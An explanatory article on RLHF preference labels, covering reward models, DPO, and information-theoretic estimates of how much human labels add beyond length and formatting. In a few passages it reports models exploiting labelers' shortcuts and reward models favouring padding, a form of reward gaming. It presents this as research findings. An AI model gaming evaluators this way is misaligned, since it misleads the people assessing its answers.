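# How much human preference labels add beyond length, formatting and other cheap signals

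## What preference labels do in training, and what cheap priors are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people like. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The prompt and its two answers are a preference pair, and the record of which answer they chose is a preference label. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and nearly all leading chat models since then have been trained with some version of RLHF.

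Human preference labels are expensive. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and the buyer discards much of the first batches. But part of what a model learns from the labels is available without them. People tend to choose the longer answer, or the one with headings and bullet points, and applying a rule like "prefer the longer answer" requires no people. Such a rule is a cheap prior, which is any signal that indicates which answer is better without a person having to compare the two. How much human labels add beyond cheap priors depends a good deal on what one measures.

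RLHF came to rely on pairwise choices because people find them easy to make. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per choice, and about an hour of this work taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a hand-written reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to give a model's prose a positive or descriptive style. With 60,000 comparisons they trained summarisers that copied whole sentences out of the source, and the labelers rated these very highly. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the summarisers were exploiting the labelers' reliance on simple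 heuristics, so the worry about cheap priors dates back to the start of RLHF on language models.

### The pipeline

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge, but it continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model given a question about the capital of France may produce more questions about capitals.

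Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes that by training the base model on example prompts with good answers. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for all preference training. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage.

The SFT model then generates two answers to each prompt, and a labeler picks one. Some interfaces allow ties, but Anthropic's early one used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so labelers had to favor one answer. Almost everyone reduces the result to one chosen and one rejected answer.

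The developer then fits a reward model to the labels. The reward model is usually the SFT model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number. InstructGPT's reward model was trained using 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the policy (the language model being trained) generates answers to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

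Training recipes in 2026 have more stages than this. Lambert describes recipes that combine preference training with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and the merging of several specialist models into one. Preference training still relies largely on the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952.

### From choices to scores, and from scores to a policy

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, it gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$:

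$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An answer's probability of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

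The developer fits a reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$ over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This loss does not depend on why the person chose $y_w$. Rewarding any feature that tends to accompany chosen answers will lower it, whether that feature is accuracy or bullet points. The reward model can end up relying on such features even when people do not. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a set of suspect features, including padding, correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people.

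With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In this objective, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $D$ is the set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, so it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near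 the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the starting model, reweighted by the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same result as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior. If the reward were flat, training would hand the starting model back unchanged.

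Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels, and what remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy and the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

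The average is over the labelled pairs. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ serves as a score, which is positive when the policy gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does and negative when it gives a lower one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss without a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training.

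None of this training requires human labels. A developer can replace $r$ with word count, or use a rule to choose $y_w$, and the training will still run.

### Kinds of cheap prior

A prior is "cheap" here if it doesn't require a person to look at the two answers being compared and pick one. It may still contain plenty of human judgement, because people wrote most of the pretraining text and many of the SFT examples.

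Surface features are the easiest to measure, since a short program can count words, headings and bullet points. They are also among the most visible effects of preference training. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his book, Lambert prints two answers to the question of what RLHF is, from versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The SFT version gives four paragraphs of plain prose, while the version with preference training gives numbered points with bold labels, then headed lists of applications and challenges. Lambert says the information is similar, but he doesn't dismiss the change, because he thinks style is a good part of what users value.

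Fluency is a little harder to measure. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) argues that annotators look for shortcuts, and so judge by fluency more readily than by factual accuracy, which takes effort to check. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured a related tendency using 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. They modelled the helpfulness rating as true quality plus $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability a base model assigns to the answer. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero, so raters leaned towards the more typical of two equally correct answers. Some of that may reflect real quality, since a correctness rating leaves out clarity. Either way, with this reward,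 the exact solution above gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\exp(r_{\mathrm{true}}/\beta)$, which means part of the labels' effect is to make likely answers even more likely.

The pretrained model knows facts, methods, and which sentences sound natural, and it has a fair idea of what a good answer looks like. Developers can draw on this knowledge with a prompt, or by using the model as an AI judge that picks the better answer in a pair. Lambert holds an "elicitation" view of later training, in which most of a finished model's potential is already in the base model and the remaining stages bring it out. He does not think those stages are superficial. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can produce long chains of reasoning and better scores on a wide range of tests.

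Sometimes the way a pair is produced determines the label before anyone has generated the answers. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters only. The prompt is run once with that constraint and once without, and the answer that obeys it is labelled as chosen. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) use model size to assign labels in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They pair an answer from a 3-billion-parameter model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, and always label the larger model's answer as the winner. They acknowledge that this label will sometimes be wrong, but nobody has to read the answers to assign it.

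### When length is a fair signal

Rewarding length is often not an error, because longer answers can contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examines why longer answers win when GPT-4 is the judge. It splits the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information the answer holds. The paper's GPT-4 judge rewarded content rather than length itself. When the same GPT-4 answer was pasted three times over, which tripled its length but added no information, it won less than half the time against the original. Answers written to be detailed beat the original, and concise ones lost to it.

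Human preference may well depend on length too. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves this question open, because thorough explanations usually rate higher than vague ones and users sometimes explicitly ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two ways of removing length from the reward lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some of the best current reward models overcorrect and penalise verbose answers. The paper's standard, that length alone should not affect the score when correctness is equal, seems sensible.

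In medicine, by contrast, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical questions and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer but tended to score worse on the ratings that mattered for safety. The value of extra words depends on their content, which a word count doesn't measure.

### A label that teaches nothing new

Suppose someone asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth. Answer A gives the steps in eighty words: let the wax harden, scrape off what comes away, lay a paper towel over the rest, press it with a warm iron so that the paper soaks up the wax, then wash the cloth. Answer B is "Scrape it off and wash the cloth." A labeler picks A. The rule "prefer the longer answer" also picks A, without needing a labeler. The labeler may have chosen A for the trick with the iron and never noticed its length, but the label records only the choice, which the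 length rule already predicted. Someone who already trusts that rule learns almost nothing from the label.

Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair's update by $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$, which is large only when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Suppose a policy already trained on pairs labelled by length scores A above B by 3. A human label for A then has a weight of about 0.05. If one detail of A is changed so that it recommends the iron's hottest setting, which would scorch the cloth, the labeler picks B. If the policy's scores stay the same, that label has a weight of about 0.95, twenty times as much.

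How redundant a label is depends on what the policy has already learned. At the start of DPO, the policy equals the reference model, so all the scores are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. A label that merely agrees with the length rule will therefore still change a fresh policy, but the length rule could have produced the same change.

### Prediction, replacement and savings

Arguments about cheap priors often conflate three questions: how well a prior predicts the labels, how much worse a policy gets when the prior replaces them, and how many human labels a substitute saves. Each is measured in a different unit, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

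The simplest test is prediction, which measures how often a rule picks the same answer as the person across a set of labelled pairs. Chance is 50%. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that always picking the longer answer matched 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to open questions. A reward model trained on the labels matched 61.5%.

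Replacement requires training runs. Start two policies from the same SFT model, train one on the labels and the other on the prior, and compare the results. The usual yardstick is the win rate, the share of prompts on which an evaluator prefers one model's answer to another's. Hu and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{WinRate}(m,b)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{Q_e(z_m\mid x)>Q_e(z_b\mid x)\}\big]$$

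where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of models $m$ and $b$ to prompt $x$, $Q_e$ is their quality in the eyes of evaluator $e$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The recovered fraction then compares the two gains:

$$F=\frac{W_{\mathrm{prior}}-W_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{W_{\mathrm{labels}}-W_{\mathrm{SFT}}}$$

Each $W$ is a win rate against the same opponent with the same evaluator. If the opponent is the SFT model, $W_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is 50%. A value of 1 means the prior did as well as the labels, and 0 means it gained nothing over the SFT model. Values above 1 or below 0 are also possible.

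On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues' policy with a length-only reward beat the SFT model 56% of the time, and the policy trained on the labels beat it 58% of the time. The length-only reward therefore recovered three quarters of the gain, $F=(56-50)/(58-50)=0.75$, although length predicts people's choices only a little better than chance.

Training pushes a policy in the same direction over and over, so a weak predictor can be a decent replacement for preference labels if the direction is good, and a strong predictor can be a bad one if the policy overshoots. In an extreme example, Geng and colleagues took a model that used 5.9 bold section headings per answer and trained it on pairs in which an answer with three headings always beat an answer with two. Afterwards it produced 81.1 headings per answer, and nearly every word had become a heading. When the answer with two headings always won,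 the figure fell to 1.1, and when both answers had the same number, it hardly changed. A policy can therefore move far outside the range of the pairs it trained on.

The recovered fraction $F$ is sensitive to noise because it is a ratio of two small differences. On a test of 500 prompts, the size Singhal and colleagues used, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the gap between 56% and 58% is within the noise. Their evaluator was also a panel of AI judges, which may itself favor longer responses. And $1-F$ measures only what the labels add beyond this one prior, as judged by this one evaluator.

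If a policy needs $n_0$ human labels to reach a given quality without a substitute and $n_1$ with one, the substitute saves $n_0-n_1$ labels. The recovered fraction $F$ doesn't determine this number. If 20,000 labels produce the full gain but the first 2,000 produce three quarters of it, a prior with $F=0.75$ replaces 2,000 labels, not 15,000. A substitute that does poorly alone may still save many labels if it handles the easy pairs and people label only the hard ones. Developers will need some labels unless they already know which direction the prior should favor, such as longer or shorter responses. If people prefer the longer response 56% of the time, it takes around 300 labels to be reasonably sure that longer beats shorter.

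## How many bits a preference label can carry

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If an event has probability $p$, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is the binary entropy

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of an event that either happens or doesn't is 1 bit if it has a 50% chance, 0.81 bits at 75%, 0.47 bits at 90%, and zero if it is certain. A preference label has two possible values, so it holds at most 1 bit, and 100,000 labels hold at most 12.5 kilobytes. If the two answers appear in random order, each position wins about half the time, which puts the entropy of a label close to 1 bit.

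Only some of that bit has to do with the answers. Let $L$ be the label, $T$ the text of the pair (the prompt and both answers), and $C$ the cheap features of the text, such as the difference in length. Because $C$ follows from $T$, the entropy of the label splits exactly:

$$H(L)=I(C;L)+I(T;L\mid C)+H(L\mid T)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given". Length, formatting and other simple features ($C$) predict $I(C;L)$ bits of the label ($L$), and a perfect reader of the full text ($T$) could predict another $I(T;L\mid C)$ bits. That reader would still have $H(L\mid T)$ bits of uncertainty, because raters make mistakes and have different tastes.

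How much the text adds depends on the prior. It adds a lot to a prior based only on word count. If the prior came from an AI judge that already predicted people's choices as well as the text allows, the text would add nothing, even though the judge would still disagree with many individual labels.

### What agreement between raters implies

Agreement rates give a rough idea of how much of the bit is noise. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that two raters each pick it with probability $q$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

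$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.73$$

which gives $q\approx 0.839$. Each rater is right about 84% of the time, and a label carries $1-h(0.839)\approx 0.36$ bits about which answer is better. The other 0.64 bits are noise. A perfect judge would match 84% of the labels, even though a second rater matches only 73%. So a reward model that matches 76% of labels beats a second rater and still has room to improve.

The "better" answer in this calculation is just the one raters tend to choose. If all raters favor long answers, they agree more often, and the 0.36 bits include that preference for length.

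The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the opposite extreme, raters all agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two raters then still agree 73% of the time ($0.46+0.27$), but the average label carries 0.46 bits, and even a perfect judge matches only 73% of labels. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs falls between the two cases. With a 73% agreement rate, the average label therefore carries between 0.36 and 0.46 bits, a fairly narrow range, but the best possible accuracy could be anywhere from 73% to 84%.

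Majority votes can help show whether all pairs are about equally hard or the disagreement comes from pairs on which labelers choose at random. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and that taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally hard and the researchers were as reliable as the labelers, the majority would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. If all the disagreement came from random choices, voting would leave agreement at 72%. The observed 77% is much closer to the equally hard case. Difficulty still matters, since agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

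The capacity of a label also varies by task. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. By the equal-difficulty formula, a helpfulness label carried 0.31 bits and a harmlessness label 0.61, about twice as much. In *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, human agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven categories. Experiments that deliberately reverse some labels reduce the capacity further.

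### Momentary noise and personal taste

The part of a label that the text can't predict has two sources. If $R$ is the identity of the rater, then

$$H(L\mid T)=I(R;L\mid T)+H(L\mid T,R)$$

Knowing who the rater is would reduce uncertainty about the label by $I(R;L\mid T)$ bits, which come from stable differences between people. The remaining $H(L\mid T,R)$ bits are noise, in that the same person might choose differently on another day.

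One way to measure that noise is to ask people twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Treating the two sessions as two independent raters gives $q=0.80$, so a single label carried about 0.28 bits about that person's own usual preference. With 75 comparisons the margin of error is at least 10 points either way, and personalised answers may be unusually hard to compare. Still, a good part of the disagreement between raters probably comes from each rater's own inconsistency.

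Some of it is stable, however. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to predict individual people's ratings, with and without information about the rater. Showing the model some of a rater's other ratings improved its predictions on all four of their large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. Demographic details added little except on political opinions, where party affiliation helped. Rough groupings were often enough, and dividing the toxicity raters into just two groups preserved 60% of the usable information about them. Their only dataset of chat preferences had about 8,000 ratings, too few for a firm result, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for RLHF.

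*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out what kind of response each label records before they combine labels. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and the paper accepts that training on it can be defensible. Someone else may have no preference and answer only because the form requires it. A third person may answer consistently but take "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the developer meant informative. Asking that person again won't reveal the misunderstanding, and the formula above counts it as taste.

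In two datasets, dropping the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These were value-laden judgments, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

### Shares of accuracy and shares of bits

Suppose a cheap prior predicts 60% of choices and a perfect preference model predicts 75%. Guessing gets 50%, so the prior achieves 10 of the 25 available percentage points, or 40% of the gain in accuracy. In bits, the prior provides $1-h(0.60)=0.029$ and the perfect model provides $1-h(0.75)=0.189$, so the prior provides only about 15% of the information. The label's one bit then splits into 0.029 bits that the prior predicts, 0.160 that the perfect model adds from the text, and 0.811 that no model can predict from the text.

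The two shares differ because, near chance, information grows with the square of the margin over 50%. For a margin $\delta$, $1-h(\tfrac12+\delta)\approx 2.9\,\delta^2$, so a prior with 40% of the margin has roughly $0.4^2=16\%$ of the bits. The fraction of the labels a prior accounts for therefore depends on whether the unit is margin or bits.

In the WebGPT figures from Singhal and colleagues, length accounted for half of the reward model's gain in accuracy but, by this formula, only a quarter of its bits. The length-only reward still recovered three quarters of the gain in win rate.

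The count in bits also depends on how the prior's confidence is spread across pairs. The figure of 0.029 assumes that the prior predicts every label with 60% confidence. A prior that predicts one label in five with certainty and the rest at 50% is also right 60% of the time, but it carries 0.2 bits per label, about seven times as much. Length is probably somewhere in between, since a large difference in length is a stronger clue than a small one. Measuring how much information length carries therefore requires the predicted probabilities as well as the accuracy.

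### Usable information

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. The coded text has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt it. For everyone else it is useless. They therefore choose a family of models $\mathcal V$ and ask how well its best member can predict:

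$$H_{\mathcal V}(L\mid T)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[T](L)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to L)=H_{\mathcal V}(L\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(L\mid T)$$

Here $f[T](L)$ is the probability that model $f$, given text $T$, assigns to the label the rater chose. The infimum is the lowest average loss over the models in $\mathcal V$, and $\varnothing$ is an empty input. The difference $I_{\mathcal V}(T\to L)$ is the usable information. It equals ordinary mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, and it is never negative if the models can ignore their input.

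The amount of usable information depends on the model family, because different models can use different features of the text. If two answers are equally long but one contains a factual error, a family that can only count words gets no information about the label, while a family that can detect the error may get nearly a full bit. Processing the text can also increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. Decrypting a message does this, as does counting the words for a small model that counts badly, so a single feature can hold more usable information than the text it came from.

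To measure what the text adds to a cheap feature, one needs the conditional version, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to L\mid C)=H_{\mathcal V}(L\mid C)-H_{\mathcal V}(L\mid C,T)$$

The information the text adds beyond the feature is the difference in loss between a model that sees only the feature and one that sees both. Subtracting the feature's score from the text's score gives a different result, because information that is easier to extract from the feature counts against the text. Hewitt and colleagues used both methods to measure how much one layer of ELMo, an early language model, reveals about parts of speech beyond what the words alone reveal. They got 0.20 bits with the first method and 0.16 with subtraction.

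Nobody can find the best model in the family, so researchers train one and hope it comes close. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tune the same model twice, once with the real input and once with an empty string, and compare the losses on held-out data. This takes little compute but is easy to get wrong. When they trained four models for too long, the estimates fell to their lowest point while accuracy had dropped only slightly, because the models assigned less probability to the right label well before they began to predict the wrong one.

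They also define a score for single examples. For a balanced preference label, it is $1+\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the model's probability for the recorded label. A label assigned 90% probability scores 0.85 bits, one assigned 50% scores zero, and one assigned 10% scores −2.3. The average score over all held-out pairs is the usable information.

### Length and text in three datasets

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) applied these measures to three preference datasets that were labelled in different ways. SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments labelled by upvotes. Anthropic's HH has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, in which crowdworkers chose between two answers from a model. UltraFeedback has 64,000 pairs labelled with scores from GPT-4 rather than from humans.

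Their main model family was T5-base, a 2019 Google model with about 220 million parameters. To test length, they gave it the difference in word count between the two answers. They also repeated the shorter answer in each SHP pair until the lengths matched, to see what T5-base could learn without a difference in length.

| Usable information for T5-base, in bits | SHP | HH-helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.117 | – |
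| Length difference alone | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Full text, once length is known | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Text with lengths made equal | 0.031 | – |
| Full text, once the equal-length text is known | 0.073 | – |

In SHP, length and the rest of the text provide about the same amount of information about the label, while in HH-helpful the rest of the text provides about twice as much as length. HH is the better guide to human preference labels because a person compared both answers and chose one. SHP's labels come from Reddit votes, which readers cast on one comment at a time, so a long comment may collect votes for reasons that have little to do with the comment it is compared with.

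By the exact split at the start of the section, the information in length plus the information the text adds beyond length should equal the information in the full text. On SHP the two parts sum to $0.066+0.069=0.135$ bits, but the full text gives 0.117. One explanation is that T5-base gets the length difference as a separate input in the conditional run, while in the full-text run it has to infer the lengths from the words and may do that badly. If so, the extra 0.018 bits were also in the full text, but the model couldn't extract them.

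Estimation error may explain the gap of 0.018 bits just as well. The equal-length text gives 0.031 bits and adding the original text gives another 0.073, for a total of 0.104, which is less than the 0.117 from the original text alone. In theory, an extra input cannot lower the total, because the best model in the family could ignore it. The shortfall of 0.013 bits must therefore come from imperfect training or a finite test set. It is not much smaller than the gap, and it is larger than the 0.01 bits that Zhang, Behzad and colleagues used as their threshold for calling a feature informative.

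Length's share of the usable information on SHP therefore depends on the calculation. Dividing 0.066 by 0.117 gives 56%, and dividing it by 0.135 gives 49%. Subtracting from 1 the fraction that the text adds after length, $1-0.069/0.117$, gives 41%.

A bigger uncertainty comes from the model used to make the estimate. Using T5-base, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues report only 0.0247 bits of usable information in UltraFeedback. In the same paper, Mistral-7B, which is about thirty times the size of T5-base, ranked 72% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly after DPO. Predictions with that accuracy provide at least 0.15 bits, six times the T5-base figure. A low estimate from T5-base is therefore weak evidence that the text lacks the information.

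Length is different because it is one number, and a small model can learn how it relates to the label about as well as a large one can. A better model would mostly extract more information from the text, so the T5-base figures probably overstate length's share of what a modern reward model could learn. On HH-helpful, that share is 0.037 of 0.116 bits, or about a third, which is best read as a rough upper limit for that dataset.

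On their own, other simple features predicted preferences less well than length did. Word rarity gave 0.006 bits on SHP, although it passed the threshold in a few specialist forums such as askscience. Swear words helped predict which answer crowdworkers found less harmful, but the rest of the text helped too. Non-English words gave just 0.0003 bits on UltraFeedback. Regression studies combine many such features in one model, which can predict preferences better than any single feature.

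### Which labels training could do without

The scores for single pairs also show which labels are hard for a model to predict. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues read the eight lowest-scoring pairs in the harmlessness data and judged three to be mislabelled and three ambiguous. In one pair, a user asks how to get a fake licence plate so the police can't find him. The recorded label favours an answer about buying fake plates over one that asks whether he is hiding from the police. That label scored −1.9 bits, meaning T5-base gave it a probability of about 13%.

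The researchers removed every harmlessness pair with a negative score, about 18% of the data, and trained Mistral-7B on the rest with DPO. The share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one rose from 60.4% to 64.6%. Removing the same number of pairs at random left it at 60.7%. DPO's measure, which compares the answers' probabilities relative to the reference model, improved less, from 72.7% to 73.5%.

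On UltraFeedback, the same filter removed nearly half the pairs. The first measure barely changed, from 55.1% to 55.5%, and DPO's measure fell from 72.4% to 71.0%. When UltraFeedback was sorted by score and split into five equal slices, training worked best on the middle slice and the one just above it, and worst on the lowest-scoring slice. The easiest pairs weren't the most useful either, which makes sense if the model could already have guessed their labels.

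In the most relevant result for length, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues dropped every SHP pair in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000 of 199,000 training pairs. Accuracy on the test set fell by 0.11%, but the trained model's answers shrank from 109 words to 57 on average. The model had apparently learned to write at length from the 89,000 discarded labels, and very little else that this test could detect. A more demanding test might have found more, since accuracy on Reddit votes doesn't measure how good the new answers are.

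### What one more label teaches

Usable information describes a whole distribution of labelled pairs, so collecting more pairs improves the estimate but doesn't shrink the quantity itself. A developer deciding whether to pay for another label needs a different quantity, which is how much that label would add to what the model has already learned.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give a formula for it. Let $\mathcal D$ be the labels seen so far and $\phi$ the parameters of the learner's preference model, about which the learner is still uncertain. The expected information from one more label is

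$$I(\phi;L\mid T,\mathcal D)=H(L\mid T,\mathcal D)-\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim p(\phi\mid\mathcal D)}\big[H(L\mid T,\phi)\big]$$

The first term is the learner's total uncertainty about the label. The second is noise, the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the right parameters, averaged over the parameters that are still possible. The difference between them is how much the learner can learn from the label. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies the same split to reward models, attributing the learnable part to having too few labels and the noise to randomness in people's choices.

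The raters described earlier are right 84% of the time. If a learner has no idea which of two answers is better, its uncertainty about the first label is 1 bit. Rater noise accounts for 0.64 bits of that, so the label provides 0.36 bits about which answer is better. If the label favours answer A, the learner now expects another rater to choose A with probability 73%. Its uncertainty about the next label falls to 0.84 bits, and a second label on the same pair provides only 0.21 bits. If that label also favours A, a third provides about 0.05 bits. The raters are equally reliable each time, but later labels add less because the learner already has evidence about which answer is better.

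If a learner already knows that people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and it considers only length, it still has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about each new label. All of that uncertainty is noise, so it can't learn anything from more labels. Houlsby and colleagues point out that methods that simply seek the most uncertain cases go wrong here, because they keep requesting labels for cases where the answer is mostly chance.

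If the learner doesn't yet know the 60% figure, it can learn it quickly. After $n$ labels, the next one adds about $0.72/n$ bits of information about a single unknown rate. At 300 labels, roughly the number needed to establish that people tend to prefer longer answers at all, each new label adds about 0.0024 bits. A reward model that reads the text has far more to learn than one rate, so its gains fall off much more slowly. It also learns more from a pair when the parameter settings that are still plausible given the earlier labels predict different winners. Random pairs often don't meet this condition, and *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that many of the resulting comparisons were redundant or uninformative.

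When most of the remaining uncertainty is noise, more labels of the same kind won't help much. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, recommends measuring more about each case instead, if there is something promising to measure. For preference labels, an obvious candidate is the rater's identity, which would let a model learn the part of the apparent noise that is personal taste.

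## How well length, formatting and other visible features predict human choices

Two answers usually differ in more than length. One may have headings, a joke or a refusal that the other lacks, and any of these could affect which one people choose. To find out which features matter, researchers fit a regression that predicts existing human labels from features of the answers. Many such studies test features chosen in advance, so they can't find a preference that nobody suspected. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) instead extracts the features from the answers automatically.

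### From embeddings to readable features

The method starts with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Movva and colleagues convert both answers in a pair into lists of 1,536 numbers and subtract one from the other:

$$e_\Delta=e_A-e_B$$

The result describes how answer A differs from answer B, but not in a form a person can read. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input into a few active features and reconstructs the input from them. Theirs has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A positive value means answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does.

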